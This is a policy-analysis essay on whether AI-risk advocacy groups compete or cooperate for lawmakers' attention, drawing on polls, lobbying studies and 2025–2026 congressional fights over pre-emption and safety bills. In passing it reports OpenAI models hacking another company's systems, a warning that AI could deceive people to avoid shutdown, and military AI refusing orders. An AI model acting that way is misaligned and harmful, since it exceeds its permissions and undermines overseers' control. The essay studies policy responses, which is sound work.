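Attention to loss of control and artificial general intelligence has grown in Congress. A tracker kept by AIPN, an advocacy group, lists 40 members who have publicly discussed either subject. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA reports that the number was "a handful" in early 2023 and has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. Another count, of 39 members, was split almost evenly between the parties, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats.

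The doubling time can't be right for the whole period. At that rate, five members would become 640 after forty months, more than the 535 in Congress. Going from five to forty takes only three doublings, or one about every 13 months. The faster rate may describe the recent past, but it can't last long, since every member would be on the list by early 2028.

Total attention to AI risks has probably risen since mid-2026. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would gather experts for a briefing open to both parties, and that Representative Ro Khanna had published a five-step plan that included certifying new models and creating a federal agency. Sanders then announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

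Members of Congress can discuss AI publicly without supporting an advocacy group's aims, though. *What Washington Says About AGI* counted roughly 20 members who take artificial general intelligence seriously. Two of them, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing an AI race to China. A group that wants development to slow down might prefer that these two spent less time on the subject.

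Voters' attention to AI looks very different depending on how pollsters ask. When the question mentions AI, concern is high. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A week later, Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast.

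When Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only around 1% mention AI, according to the head of CeSIA. AI was also missing from the 24 national problems that the Pew Research Center asked people to rate in February 2025. The problems that stood out in Pew's May 2026 results included health care costs, the deficit and inflation (Shepard, 2026). The CeSIA head believes that unprompted concern about AI is climbing fast, but even if it tripled, only around 3% of Americans would mention it.

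The small share makes it unlikely that AI groups have used up the public's willingness to think about AI. If AI's share tripled, the other issues combined would lose only two percentage points. A politician can also reasonably doubt that voters who tell a pollster they fear for human survival will remember that fear when they vote.

### When governments lost interest

Attention can also shrink. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compares two summits in the same series. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. When France hosted in early 2025, the name had changed to the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

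Whittlestone suggests several causes, including changes of government, more urgent priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI. None of these has much to do with the number of advocacy groups. The field was growing by about 30% a year at the time, so the groups were getting less attention despite making more effort.

Whittlestone wants advocates to keep trying to raise interest by making better arguments to decision-makers and the public. Groups can also look for policies that both reduce risk and advance something ministers already want, such as better preparation for cyberattacks. Such policies can give groups influence even if attention doesn't grow. Groups can also draft regulations that have no chance of passing yet, so the text is ready when interest returns.

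### Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Critics in 2023 complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with three survey experiments on 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

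Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large an impact it would have.

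The catastrophe headlines worked as intended. Compared with the control group, people who saw them rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. If these warnings had distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
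|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The p-values here are adjusted for the many comparisons in the studies. Only the increase in the first row is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

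The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction, and it only just misses that standard. It didn't recur in the larger third study, where the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The unweighted average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. People who read about extinction might therefore think present harms matter very slightly less, but the experiments rule out displacement on the scale critics feared, at least straight after reading.

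The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstated the paper's findings when it concluded that warnings about extinction clearly increase concern about present harms. The increase was clear in the first study but smaller and less certain in the third. A commenter on the post also pointed out that an effect in one direction doesn't guarantee the reverse. News about deepfakes could still make people less worried about extinction, and the effects Hoes and Gilardi report don't settle this.

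### Why concern doesn't settle what institutions do

Zhu found competition using polls that made people choose. Hoes and Gilardi found almost none, but participants in their experiments could rate both kinds of danger ten out of ten. Hearings, budgets and staff posts are more like Zhu's polls, since a committee can't, for example, hold two hearings in the same slot.

Institutions can also neglect a risk even when people worry about it as much as before. Congress could pass a law on children's use of chatbots and then move on to another subject because members felt they had dealt with AI. An agency that hired experts on bias would need different people to study biological weapons. But some remedies, such as the independent audits that Brauner and Chan proposed, could serve more than one cause.

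Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now thinks he was wrong about its effect both on individual opinion and on the coalitions that shape policy. In his view, advocates for AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he is a former critic, but he was judging from examples and had no data on hearings or money.

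In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the complaint into steps, including the claims that talk of extinction leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI and that it increases hype and investment. They offered a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT caused both it and the alarm. The same might be true of attention. If a new product makes people think about every AI risk at once, concern about extinction and bias will rise together even if the groups campaigning on them are competing. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

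Total attention to AI can grow even as AI issues compete for it, as a House roundtable in April 2026 shows. Members raised federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, sexual deepfakes, military AI that might refuse orders, and AI's energy use. Elsewhere in Congress, members were debating surveillance powers and the war with Iran, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office. The meeting took time from those other subjects, so AI as a whole gained attention, but time spent on deepfakes during the meeting left less for energy.

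One AI subject can also lead to another. A member of Congress concerned about foreign rivals, for example, could begin to ask about loss of control. In a hearing quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems.

International meetings can be more selective. The head of CeSIA reports that child safety was the main AI risk at the latest G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration left out loss of control. But the declaration had room for several risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Ministers may have omitted loss of control because they didn't believe in it rather than because child safety crowded it out.

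### Which risks people raised at the United Nations

CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, or 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned superintelligence, 15 mentioned artificial general intelligence and one used "takeover". The head of CeSIA took this as evidence that almost nobody was raising extinction, even among organisations that cared enough about AI to write in.

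A commenter objected that a submission can describe a danger without using the expected word. The commenter had an AI model read every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar. The African Union, for example, warned that AI could deceive people to avoid being shut down. The CeSIA head agreed that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow and corrected the post. But after rereading 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had flagged, the head found that only about nine, still below 1% of all submissions, described an existential danger such as extinction or humanity losing power for good.

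Both figures are useful, because a group can worry about losing control of AI without expecting extinction. The gap between 7% and 34% is harder to interpret, because the search for "cyber" would have caught any passing mention of cybersecurity, while the commenter counted only submissions that raised the concern itself. A fair comparison would require reading all the submissions for both risks in the same way.

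The counts also do not show that cyberattacks crowded out loss of control, because one submission can cover both, and a group that wrote about cyberattacks might otherwise have written about jobs. If crowding out were common, submissions that discussed cyberattacks would be less likely than others to mention loss of control. Nobody has published that comparison, although the data exist.

### What is fixed in a week, a session and a decade

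Over a week, attention is close to zero-sum, like the aide's free half-hour. A newscast has a fixed length, so two AI groups that want the same reporter to cover their reports on the same day are rivals even if they agree about everything.

A Congress lasts two years, which is long enough for priorities to change. In 2023 and 2024, senators held three private briefings and nine forums on AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* says AI then received little attention until Anthropic's Mythos model revived interest in 2026. Some of that contrast must reflect the article's emphasis, since the number of members discussing loss of control was rising. But AI's share of hearings and staff time can clearly change a great deal within a session, while the number of days on which the Senate can vote hardly changes.

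Over a decade, AI could become one of the few issues that voters name without prompting, or it could fade like many others. While 1% of people name AI, its advocates mostly compete with other causes. If 20% did, the limit on total public attention would leave AI less room to grow, and the groups would have more reason to fight over which AI risk came first.

### Events or advocates

Recent surges in attention have closely followed events. In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into another company's systems, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order dangerous AI systems to shut down. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, links the bill directly to that admission. LaCasse attributes September's proposals to concern about losing control of AI after the summer's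 incidents. OpenAI added to the pressure when its head of global affairs publicly asked to work with Congress on national safety rules.

Those incidents can't explain everything, because the tracker had reached 40 members before they happened. Advocates had already been active by then. ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 constituent messages it helped to send. But AI was also improving quickly, and members could read about that in the news.

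The overall trends can't separate these causes. If five members became forty while the field grew by 30% a year, and advocacy caused all of the increase, the elasticity of attention would be about 2.4. That is well above 1, the level at which even groups with no shared goals help each other. The same calculation for the period between the 2023 and 2025 summits would give a negative number, because the field grew while governments lost interest. Since the estimate changes sign between periods, it mostly reflects something other than advocacy.

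Events probably determined when lawmakers paid attention, and advocates had more effect on what lawmakers then did. The messages ControlAI helped to send asked for a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders proposed one. British MPs proposed an emergency shutdown power, drafted with ControlAI's input, four months before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. There is no evidence that either American bill came from these efforts, and an emergency shutdown is an obvious response to an AI system that has escaped. But a lawmaker who suddenly wants to act will find it easier to adopt an existing proposal, and that is when groups with different proposals are most likely to compete.

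## Evidence on lobbying together: whether separate voices add up

Groups that might otherwise offer a lawmaker rival proposals can agree on one and lobby for it together, hoping that a committee will take ten organisations more seriously than one. Political scientists have tested this on thousands of bills and hundreds of federal rules. Most found that a coalition helps if its members differ from each other, but that joining with similar organisations may add very little.

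### Bills in congressional committees

Most bills in Congress die because no committee spends time on them. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) looked for what bills considered by committees had in common, using 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. The non-profit Maplight had searched news stories, websites and letters to Congress for each bill's supporters and opponents. Lorenz counted a bill as considered if a committee held a markup (a session to amend the text) or sent it on to the full chamber.

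He compared the two sides of each bill by number of organisations, campaign contributions from the interests they represented, and "interest diversity", the number of different industries and causes on each side. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

| Supporters' lead over opponents | Increase compared | Change in the chance of consideration |
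|---|---|---|
| Different industries and causes | About 18 | +9.3 percentage points |
| Organisations | About 43 | −10.8 percentage points |
| Campaign contributions | About $77 million | No clear change |

Each row holds the other measures constant, so the second row describes a coalition that grows without becoming more varied. In practice, a new supporter changes several measures at once. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of consideration and its supporters already outnumber its opponents. Lorenz's estimates imply that ten more supporters from interests already on its side would lower the chance to about 18%, while ten from new interests would raise it to about 23.5%. If opponents far outnumbered supporters instead, ten more supporters from existing interests would raise the chance to about 24%, and ten from new interests would raise it to about 31%, because committees were more likely to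 take up closely contested bills.

A ninth organisation that warns about loss of control would therefore do little to help a bill that already had the support of eight, unless the bill's opponents outnumbered its supporters. A nurses' union would probably help more. But the bill's sponsor would matter more than either. The odds of consideration were about twelve times as high for a bill sponsored by a majority-party member of the committee as for one sponsored by a minority-party member who was not on the committee.

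Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs don't want to spend scarce time on bills that will fail later (LegBranch, *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*). A varied coalition has connections to many different legislators, so its support is a useful sign that a bill can pass. This sign should matter most when passing a bill is hard, and he found a stronger relationship when control of the government was split between parties.

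However, promising bills may attract varied coalitions. A trade association that expects a bill to move has a reason to endorse it, and a bill that benefits many industries would be easier to pass even if none of them lobbied. Lorenz allowed for the total number of groups lobbying, the number of cosponsors and the sponsor's position. He also argued that nobody has shown that groups that join late come mainly from new interests and mainly in support. His assumption that they do not is reasonable, but he did not test it.

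Lorenz's sample also over-represents bills that were already doing well, since Maplight chose newsworthy ones. Committees approved about 21% of the bills in the sample, compared with 7% of all bills. He thinks this makes his estimates too small, if anything.

Breadth may help a coalition only when its issue is prominent. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Varied coalitions got their way more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less often on issues that attracted little. Junk suggests that policymakers worry more about narrow support when many people are watching, and that outside pressure makes unlike partners cooperate better. If she is right, a broad alliance on AI is worth more now than it would have been before 2023.

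### Rules written by federal agencies

American agencies have to publish their draft rules, invite comments and explain in the final rule how they responded. Groups often sign comments together, which leaves a public record of who worked with whom. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) used this record to study nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015.

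Dwidar measured influence by how much wording a comment shared with the final rule. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she explained that groups often suggest precise wording and agencies often copy it, so she searched for matches with plagiarism-detection software. A comment might match the final rule only because both quoted the agency's draft, so she removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments. The new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones.

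Agencies adopted more wording from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group. Combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not have this effect. AI groups tend to advertise their support from both parties, but this result suggests that agency officials may not care about it. Members of Congress have more reason to care, because they need each other's votes.

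Dwidar also found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence, which conflicts with Lorenz's results. In the 2019 interview she had reported no advantage for richer coalitions, so the finding about money may depend on how she set up the analysis. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, a related study of groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, found that a coalition's variety and money predicted influence, but that working in a coalition did not by itself.

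Shared wording between comments and a rule is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. An agency may have planned a change before any coalition asked for it, and longer comments share more words with a rule partly because of their length. Varied coalitions may also form around requests that an agency would find easy to accept.

### Whom congressional staff believe

An experiment can avoid that problem because the researcher decides which coalition supports which request. In *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, the political scientist Timothy LaPira recruited congressional staff in Washington to take part in simulated lobbying on health policy. Each participant dealt with credible and less credible coalitions, some making moral arguments and others offering evidence. Since the same people faced every combination, their existing political preferences could not fully explain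 differences in how they responded.

Staff gave priority to issues that credible coalitions supported. Evidence also helped, but only with staff who rejected any option that failed on one important point rather than weighing its strengths against its weaknesses. A little-known AI advocacy group might therefore gain more from a respected partner than from a better report.

But LaPira varied the credibility of the coalitions and the kind of argument, not the number of groups, so we can't tell from his results whether a tenth credible organisation adds anything to the first nine. Staff may also behave differently when their member could lose votes over a real bill.

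### Money and the advantage of the status quo

Even a credible and varied coalition can fail, and most coalitions that want something new do. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. To avoid studying only well-known disputes, they asked lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently. They then followed each issue for about four years.

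Baumgartner and colleagues found that little changed on most issues, and that defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource compared. The researchers reasoned that if money bought policy, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data make 80% very unlikely, but a true rate of 60% remains possible because some of the comparisons covered only 40 or 55 issues.

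They offer two explanations for the weak effect of money. Rich and poor organisations often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. When one side looks likely to succeed, its opponents also mobilise. In the fight over trade with China, for example, the House Democrats' vote-counting operation worked against the White House, three former presidents and much of American business.

Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, were more useful than money. Having more of them was weakly correlated with success on three of the four outcome measures (0.15 to 0.18). This is encouraging for advocacy groups, since the citizens' groups in the study spent about a sixth as much on lobbying as the corporations did.

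Money may have more influence over which issues reach Washington at all. *Who cares about the lobbying agenda?* (Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2012) compared the same 98 issues with the problems that Americans told pollsters were most important, and found no resemblance. More than 70% of the issues got no coverage on network television news. AI regulation gets far more coverage than that, so these results are a better guide to the general difficulty of changing policy than to the odds of any AI bill passing.

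### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In late June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who had opposed this moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who supported it. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses.

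The exemption could have divided the opposition by giving child-safety groups most of what they wanted. But it covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Legal analysts pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge the laws the compromise was meant to protect. Child-safety groups rejected the deal, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

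The two kinds of group seem to have made each other more effective. The child-safety groups had a cause that senators in both parties wanted to be seen supporting, and without it few senators would have cared about the legal wording. The analysts gave those groups a reason to refuse an offer that might otherwise have looked generous.

The alliance was also unusually broad. Leicht describes it as including people who in 2016 would have attended the Democratic convention and others who would have helped run Breitbart News, a right-wing website. Lorenz's work suggests that this variety should have impressed committee chairs.

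However, the margin overstates what the groups achieved. Once Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the moratorium was going to fail, so senators had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and a Republican senator might well give more weight to a governor of her own party than to any advocacy group.

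### The Great American AI Act

The alliance's members had agreed that states should keep their AI laws, but not on what Congress would have to offer to change their position. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte raised this question on 4 June 2026, when they and four colleagues released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The six were evenly split between Democrats and Republicans.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would apply to developers of advanced AI with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements.

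In exchange, the draft would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office said the draft would turn safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal ones, and that state attorneys general could keep enforcing the standards.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify overriding existing state laws, which he said did far more for children and consumers.

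Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed the pre-emption clause. A group of House Democrats working on AI policy rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying that many of the organisations they had consulted agreed with them. The groups' opposition had evidently reached lawmakers, although politicians also cite allies to support positions they already hold. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

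A few days before Trahan released the text, Americans for Responsible Innovation started running advertisements in Massachusetts, her state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Leicht complains that they ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked pre-emption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The draft left states free to regulate the use of AI, so linking pre-emption to these harms depended on the opponents' belief that the pre-emption clause would restrict states more in practice than its wording suggested.

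Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed anyway, and worries more about discouraging the next politician with a new idea. Trahan was not deterred. In September she was still promoting the bill, which she said should "just be the start", and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Other politicians may have been deterred, but they would be hard to identify because there is no record of bills that nobody proposed.

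In Leicht's reconstruction, the groups refused for two reasons. They expected better offers as public concern grew and states passed more laws. They also needed to keep the unions and child-safety groups that had joined them in 2025 and would not accept the trade. On this view, no Democrat can build a majority for AI regulation without those allies, so a safety group that made a separate deal could not get that deal passed.

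The first of these bets looked fairly good by September. Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, which goes well beyond requiring companies to publish plans. But the summer's security incidents probably did more to improve the offer than the groups' refusal did, and the bill had not become law.

The draft also had problems unrelated to advocacy groups. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Without Scalise's support, the draft was unlikely to reach a vote.

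### The September letter and the Senate talks

In early September 2026, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill on AI safety. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it within a week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the draft bill's terms, which Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would be legally required to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

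The twenty organisations that wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September were trying to influence this bill. Eight, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, appear from their names or work to focus mainly on AI. The others included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Issue One, which works on democracy reform. Five people signed as individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

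All of these organisations signed a statement that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". In 2023, many groups working on existing harms complained that such warnings drew attention away from their causes. Three years later, organisations best known for product testing and children's media were repeating the warnings to the Senate.

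The list is less varied by the measures political scientists use. It includes no union, company or professional association, so it lacks the mix of organisation types that helped Dwidar's coalitions. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had opposed the June draft, did not sign. Nor did PauseAI or ControlAI, which want more drastic limits than those requested in the letter.

The reported Senate draft partly met the letter's demand for binding government standards, but conflicted with its demand that states stay free to go further. The letter's wording left a little room to bargain. In one sentence the signatories asked Congress to preserve the states' right to add their own rules, and in the next they objected to replacing strong state laws with *weaker* federal standards. A signatory could oppose all pre-emption, or only pre-emption that weakened strong state laws, and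 still agree with most of the letter.

That ambiguity also divided senators. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported her public concerns five days before the letter. Meanwhile, President Trump was calling the alarm over AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to regulate themselves.

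The letter probably arrived too late to affect the Senate's timetable. On the day the groups sent it, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to approve a narrower bill without a recorded vote. His bill would require an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", that companies control. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would also let the government order a shutdown.

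By the end of September the main talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the two parties still had no agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. Kennedy had already said that passing an AI law would probably be impossible in that session too. Any bill that fails to pass by January dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

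The Democrats' victory in the midterms changes who will bargain over the next version. Lieu had promised that his group of House Democrats would give Jeffries an AI framework by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority. But Trump will still be president, so any bill will need Democratic votes and his signature. Lorenz found varied coalitions most useful in these conditions. The House's new bipartisan AI caucus might make such a coalition easier to build.

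### Agreeing to block and agreeing to a deal

These three cases suggest that broad coalitions may be good at blocking bills and bad at bargaining over them. Groups that want to stop a bill can each have a different reason. To support one, they have to agree on what they are willing to give up. An example with invented numbers shows how allies can become rivals without changing their goals. Each number is what a group would gain or lose compared with no federal law:

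| | State laws overridden, no federal rules | State laws overridden, strong rules on advanced AI | The same, with weaker AI rules and new protections for children and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control group | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Child-safety group | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Union | −2 | −1 | +1 |

All three groups oppose the first bill, which resembles the 2025 moratorium. The second is zero-sum among them, because the loss-of-control group gains exactly what the others lose. If that group stays loyal to its allies, it gives up a law it wants, but if it leaves, the others lose the protection of state laws and it may have nobody to help with the next fight. The third bill would benefit everyone in the coalition, but Congress would have to settle three arguments at once, and the bill would probably attract more opponents.

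Lorenz's findings seem to contradict this pattern, since the varied coalitions he studied helped bills to advance. But he could observe only coalitions that had agreed on a bill. If safety groups, unions and child-safety groups had wanted a deal in 2026 but failed to agree on its terms, his method would have recorded a bill with few supporters rather than a broad coalition that bargained badly.

Groups with different interests do sometimes agree on something new. Baumgartner and colleagues describe AIDS activists and drug companies, who usually fought over prices, jointly asking Congress for more money to buy medicine for people without adequate insurance. The companies each paid $5,000 towards the campaign, the activist groups each paid $500, and the campaign succeeded. Neither side had to give anything up to make the request, and nobody openly opposed it. Such groups would find it much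 harder to agree on a bill that overrides state AI laws, because it takes something away from some of them.

The advantage of the status quo alone may also explain all three AI cases. Congress did not override state laws in 2025, did not adopt the June draft, and had no agreed Senate bill when the talks stopped. Someone who knew nothing about the groups could have predicted each result by assuming that nothing would change. To show that breadth matters, researchers would have to find that broad coalitions block more bills than narrow ones do, and that this advantage shrinks when they try to pass bills.

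Lorenz's data could be used for part of that test. He subtracted the opponents' variety from the supporters', which assumes that an extra kind of opponent hurts a bill as much as an extra kind of supporter helps it. Estimating the two effects separately would show whether variety is more useful for blocking bills than for passing them.

A 2027 bill that set binding standards and required independent audits but still overrode state laws could provide another test. It would meet two of the September letter's three main demands and go against the third. If the AI safety groups that signed the letter mostly supported the bill, and the consumer and child-safety groups that signed mostly opposed it, the allies of 2025 would be competing over whose demands Congress meets.

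## Evidence on trust: whether one group's conduct helps or harms the others

Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies took a risk when they signed the September letter alongside groups that warn of human extinction. If a more extreme campaigner acted outrageously, lawmakers might think less of everyone who shared the cause, or they might see the signatories as reasonable by comparison. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions, nearly all of it from older movements such as civil rights and climate.

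### The radical flank effect

A movement's more radical groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect in a 1984 article on the funding of American civil rights groups. Haines points out in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group counts as radical only relative to what its audience considers legitimate. A campaign that shocks a senator may therefore seem ordinary to a student.

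A radical group can make a moderate group look more reasonable by contrast. It can also make the moderate group look guilty by association, because people assume that groups with the same cause behave alike. Tirole's model of shared reputation includes only association.

Haines concluded that black radicals had led white donors to support moderate civil rights organisations, although many people believed the radicals had hurt the mainstream movement by provoking a white backlash. He compared the outside income of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while that of the most radical groups fell after 1965. He made a similar argument about Congress, which met several of the moderates' old demands in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting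 Rights Act of 1965.

Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46% of the income figures were missing or were Haines's estimates. She also lists the Black Panthers among the radicals whose threat Haines thought had influenced Congress, but the Panthers formed in 1966, after both laws had passed.

Even with complete figures, cause and effect would be hard to separate. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) observe in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. They ran two experiments to avoid this problem.

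### What the experiments found

In one experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest. A second experiment repeated this with 1,656 people and two climate groups, and support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among the rest.

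Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each half of either experiment, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderate group about 54% of the time. The effect didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found a larger effect in Britain. Their 485 participants read a made-up newspaper article about two student groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable food. When the second group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher than when both groups were peaceful. A similar experiment with 455 Americans, about a campaign against fracking, found a difference of only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

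Three of these four experiments measured support on a seven-point scale, so their results are easy to compare. The table shows how support changed when one group used radical tactics instead of peaceful ones:

| Experiment | Support for the moderate group | Support for the radical group |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, US | +0.24 | −0.95 |
| University food, UK | +0.76 | −1.50 |
| Fracking, US | +0.27 | −1.63 |

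The radical group lost about twice as much support as the moderate group gained in the British experiment, and four to six times as much in the American ones, so the two groups together had less support than if both had been peaceful. The contrast helps a moderate group when a radical one already exists, but it is a poor reason for a donor to create a radical group, unless only the moderate group's support matters.

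There was also some evidence of association. The British participants supported the peaceful group more when the other group was violent, but they also rated it as slightly more extreme, even though its description was the same. In Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, radical tactics made people think others approved of the moderate group. After the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate group was negative. Contrast and association probably operate at the same time, and the experiments measure their net effect.

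That balance may be less favourable outside an experiment. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes comparison easy, and nobody was trying to persuade them that the groups were the same. Most British participants also already sympathised with environmentalism. In the fracking experiment, the peaceful group seemed to gain only among sympathisers, though Dasch and colleagues couldn't show clearly that sympathisers reacted differently from others.

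### Radical demands and radical tactics

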